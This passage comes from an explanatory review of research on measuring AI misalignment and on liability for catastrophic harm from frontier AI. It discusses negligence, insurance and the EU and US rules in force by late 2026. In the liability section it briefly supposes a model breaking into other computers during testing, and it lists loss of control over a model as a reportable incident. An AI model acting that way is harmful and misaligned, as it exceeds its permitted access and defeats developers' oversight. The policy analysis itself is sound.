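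In an appendix to the preprint, Kierans and colleagues analyze AI risk, drawing on a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. That paper argued that AI could raise the risk of human extinction without ever matching people's general abilities. It could intensify conflicts between states, or between states and companies, and so worsen dangers such as nuclear war and runaway climate change. If so, disagreement among people is part of the problem that alignment researchers need to study. The misalignment score could help describe who opposes whom in such a conflict, but it has no term for weapons or escalation. The appendix relies on the other research it cites to support the claim that the danger exists.

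Kierans presented the work to a general audience in the Conversation article of April 14, 2025, three days after the paper appeared in the proceedings. In the version Stuff republished, Kierans tells policymakers that frameworks of this kind offer a way to measure misalignment in systems already in use and to create standards for alignment. The paper itself did not measure any such system. Kierans acknowledges the main obstacle, that surveys can show what people want but the goals of AI agents are much harder to learn, and writes that "for now, it's impossible to know whether an AI system is truly aligned."

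A web search found no later papers that cite the work, though such a search can miss papers that name it only in their reference lists. The search also found no public reviews or published criticism. The 2023 version thanks anonymous reviewers at both workshops for feedback and suggested reading, but does not describe their objections.

LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar position by a different route in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which asks whether an AI system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". LaCroix starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, which concerns what can go wrong when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it. In the 2023 workshop paper, Kierans and colleagues had noted that others were applying this problem to AI safety, but complained that nobody discussed how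 to measure how misaligned principals and agents are.

LaCroix divides misalignment into three axes: objectives, information and principals. The shopping case has all three. The recommender maximizes checkout value although the retailer wants profit, the retailer may not learn which sales were bad until the returns arrive, and the customer and the retailer want different things from the same system. The misalignment score covers the first and third as conflicts between goals but leaves out what each party knows. Two retailers would have the same score today even if one could predict the returns and might fix the recommender within a week, while the other couldn't and might leave it running for years.

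LaCroix also draws a different practical conclusion, that technical design alone cannot solve alignment and institutions have to manage it continually by deciding how to set objectives, how to evaluate systems and how the people affected can contest the results. Kierans and colleagues likewise warn against purely technical solutions, but they propose a way to measure misalignment. In the forum case, the owners might learn from a score that some users and the moderator are in conflict, but the Italian user would still need somewhere to appeal.

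## Liability for catastrophic risks in frontier AI development

Kierans's next paper, *Catastrophic Liability*, is about one such institution, liability law. In it, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) ask who should be held responsible for large-scale harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Coauthors Kaley Rittichier and Utku Sonsayar are in UConn's philosophy department, and Avijit Ghosh, another coauthor, also worked on the misalignment score.

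The argument's premises are that a model can do harm while a company is still developing it and that outsiders cannot check the company's safety claims. For instance, somebody might steal an unreleased model, or the model might break into other computers during a test. Rules that apply only once a product is on sale would come too late in both cases. The lack of outside checks also makes liability hard to establish, because a victim who can't find out which tests a developer ran will struggle to show that it ran too few.

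### Systemic risk and high-risk uses

The paper's subtitle refers to "systemic risks", a term that the EU's AI Act defines separately from "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. Even a simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, because it affects people's livelihoods. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm that arises from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever their customers use them for.

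The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below this threshold. A developer can estimate the amount of computing before training ends, so the rule can apply during development. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, because a more efficient training method could produce the same capabilities with less.

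### The negligence argument

Kierans and colleagues argue that some developers may already be breaching a legal duty. In US law, people are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and harm somebody as a result. Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive.

*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, is usually cited for the rule that a company can be negligent even if it follows industry practice. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed the forecast because the tugs had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

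The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its voluntary guidance on AI risk, advises developers to have a way of halting development when a system becomes too dangerous. If reasonable care requires this, a developer without such a plan may already be in breach, even if none of its competitors has one.

The argument is sound but limited, because a court need not adopt NIST's advice as the legal standard. The tugboat case was also easier because a radio was cheap and would have picked up the forecast, whereas a plan to halt development would be very expensive to carry out, even if writing it is cheap. A developer could argue that relying on other safeguards was reasonable.

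Besides breach, a negligence claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty, that the breach caused their injury, and that they suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. A developer without a plan owes no compensation until someone suffers such damage.

Causation may be the hardest part of a liability claim. If a developer never noticed that its model was dangerous, a plan to stop once it noticed would not have prevented the harm. If a terrorist used the model to help make a weapon, the developer could argue that the terrorist would have succeeded without it, or that the crime was too remote from the developer's own conduct.

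### Damage that no company could pay for

Even if a claim would succeed, the threat of liability may not be enough to make a developer take precautions, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and could spend $1 billion to cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $10 billion on average. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so it would save only $0.5 billion on average, half of what the precaution costs.

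Under one proposal, published on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2025, frontier AI companies would share any catastrophic damages that exceed what one of them can pay. Each company would then have a reason to care about its competitors' safety, but careful companies would also pay for damage caused by careless ones.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Anyone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger is already strictly liable. Weil would add punitive damages, since ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it. If courts awarded punitive damages for smaller accidents, a developer would pay for some of the risk of a disaster before one happened.

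The Future of Life Institute also supports strict liability in its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), arguing that proving negligence is "an impossible burden" when a few companies hold the evidence. This is somewhat overstated for the United States, where claimants can demand internal documents once they have sued, though they can obtain only documents that exist. Even under strict liability, claimants would still have to prove causation.

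### Court-ordered disclosure in Europe

The paper is unreliable on whether European courts can order AI companies to disclose evidence. Kierans and colleagues first attribute this power, correctly, to Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive, but then cite it to the AI Act, whose Article 3 is a list of definitions.

The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of the duty of care if a company refused. The Commission withdrew it before it became law, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Because the disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, it might not have applied to a frontier model still in development.

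European claimants still have the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers software and lets courts order disclosure of evidence in claims over defective products. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. But the directive is of little use against a developer whose model causes harm before it goes on the market.

### Lessons from four industries

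Kierans and colleagues draw on four industries that already deal with dangerous or complicated technology. For nuclear power, they discuss the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes US reactor operators carry insurance and pay into a common fund after a serious accident, but caps the total they owe. The fund makes it likely that victims will get some compensation, but the cap leaves operators with no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it.

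The nuclear analogy is weaker on causation because, as Reddy points out in an essay on AI insurance, harm is fairly easy to trace to a failed reactor, but a biological attack is much harder to trace back through several steps to a model's answers. Nuclear operators also need a licence and admit government inspectors, so liability was never the main thing keeping reactors safe.

The other nuclear example is what Kierans and colleagues call the "strategic overlooking" of risks before the 2011 Fukushima accident. The plant's operator had warnings of a large tsunami and did not act on them in time. Japanese law already made nuclear operators liable without limit and without proof of fault, so the accident suggests that liability alone may not make companies look for dangers. Studying a hazard creates evidence that the company knew about it, which gives the company a reason not to look. The comparison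 is unfair to AI developers in one respect, because engineers could estimate the tsunami risk from past tsunamis, while AI developers have no past AI catastrophes to base estimates on.

The aviation software standard DO-178C offers a model for documentation. It requires developers of critical aircraft software to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, with the strictest demands where a failure could bring down the plane. AI developers can't copy this directly, because a language model's behaviour comes from training and no list of requirements covers everything its users might ask. They could still record their training data, test results and decisions to proceed, and a court would need those records to judge whether they took reasonable care.

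If a doctor follows bad advice from an AI tool, the blame may belong to the doctor, the hospital or the developer, and it helps to know what each of them saw and decided. But the doctor is an identifiable professional with a duty to a particular patient, while a stranger who uses a model to plan an attack has no such role and may have no money to pay damages. Fault is easier to trace for an accident inside a laboratory, since the developer may be the only party involved.

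Kierans and colleagues borrow the shared reporting of vulnerabilities from cybersecurity, where it lets everyone who uses a faulty program learn about the fault and fix it. This works well when there is a patch. A model's ability to help with weapons may have no equivalent fix, and a public report of how to get around its safeguards could help attackers first. Such reports would probably have to go confidentially to a government office or other developers.

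### The recommendations

Kierans and colleagues address their recommendations to policymakers, standards bodies and industry. Overall, they call for comprehensive safety documentation and clear accountability when something goes wrong. Kierans also worked on a separate white paper on open standards for documenting and verifying AI safety, the Safety Assurance Index, which won third place at a 2025 hackathon, according to Kierans's web page.

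It makes sense to involve companies, policymakers and standards bodies. A company could start keeping candid records now, but it would be creating evidence for future claimants while its competitors created none. Policymakers can remove that disadvantage by making the records compulsory. Standards bodies can specify what the records must contain, so that companies can't comply with long but merely reassuring documents.

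Documentation rules would be easier to enforce than the minimum alignment scores Kierans suggested earlier, because an inspector can check whether a test took place without working out anyone's goals. But a company can accurately document a dangerous model and release it anyway, so someone still has to decide which test results should stop a release.

### The case against relying on liability

Companies that face liability usually insure against it, so insurers would help decide which precautions are worth the money. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that this would make AI much safer, because insurers tried something similar in cybersecurity and mostly failed.

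In 2012, US officials hoped that cyber insurers would identify effective protections and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers instead relied on questionnaires, as *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums then doubled or tripled.

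Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to insure. Insurers have few incidents to learn from, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead all those businesses to file claims at once.

Tech Policy Press, however, credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a standard precaution. Both accounts could be right, since insurers may be able to spread a simple safeguard even if they can't tell good security from bad.

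Missing data also doesn't always make a risk uninsurable. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that the US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. They propose doing the same for AI catastrophes, with one group inventing detailed scenarios and another estimating their probability and cost. This could give insurers a starting point, though the probabilities of unprecedented events would still be guesses.

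Insurers may not stay in the market long enough to learn. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A developer without insurance pays for accidents itself, which should make it more careful about those it can afford. Liability is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because it cannot pay more than it owns.

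The most serious difficulty for Kierans's proposals is that liability can discourage documentation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers cyber insurers supply after an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because claimants might use the information. Kierans and colleagues want both more liability and better records, but more liability could make the records worse unless the law requires them.

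Schwarcz and Wolff favour rules set in advance, including compulsory reporting, audits and tests. They therefore agree with much of what Kierans and colleagues want, and disagree mainly about how much liability would add. Even an advocate of making liability central to AI governance concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability does little to fund safety research, whose benefits go to everyone.

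### The law in December 2026

The EU has the strongest powers. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Those developing the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are doing so, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, as explained in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

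Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

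Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Rules for many high-risk uses will now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

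In the United States, the states have legislated first. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this approach the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the main duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with revenues above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model or the loss of control over one,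 if someone is hurt or killed. The state's public records law does not cover the reports.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California's limit is $1 million even for an incident that does more than $1 billion in damage, so the fine would be less than 0.1% of the harm. These limits apply to what the states can collect, not to victims' negligence claims.

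The federal government has tried to override state AI laws but so far has not passed a statute to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026, a White House framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws.

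The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill before Congress since July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill preserves generally applicable law, which would probably include ordinary negligence claims.

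These laws adopt much of what Kierans and colleagues propose on documentation but little on liability. Large developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Incident reports go to the authorities, but New York keeps its reports confidential, so other developers may not learn from them as software companies learn from shared vulnerability reports. The EU goes furthest towards letting an outsider check safety claims, because it has the power to test models. None of the laws creates strict liability or a common compensation fund.

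The new duties also change the negligence argument. More large developers will have some kind of written plan, so claimants will less often be able to argue that a developer had none. But if a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, claimants can cite that framework as the standard it failed to meet, which may persuade a court more easily than citing voluntary advice from NIST.

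The overlap is not evidence that the paper influenced anyone, and the AI Act was already law when the paper appeared. Kierans and colleagues presented it as a poster at the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2025 and submitted it to that year's conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Kierans's page, which may be out of date, still lists it as submitted. A search found no published version beyond the preprint and no confirmed citations.
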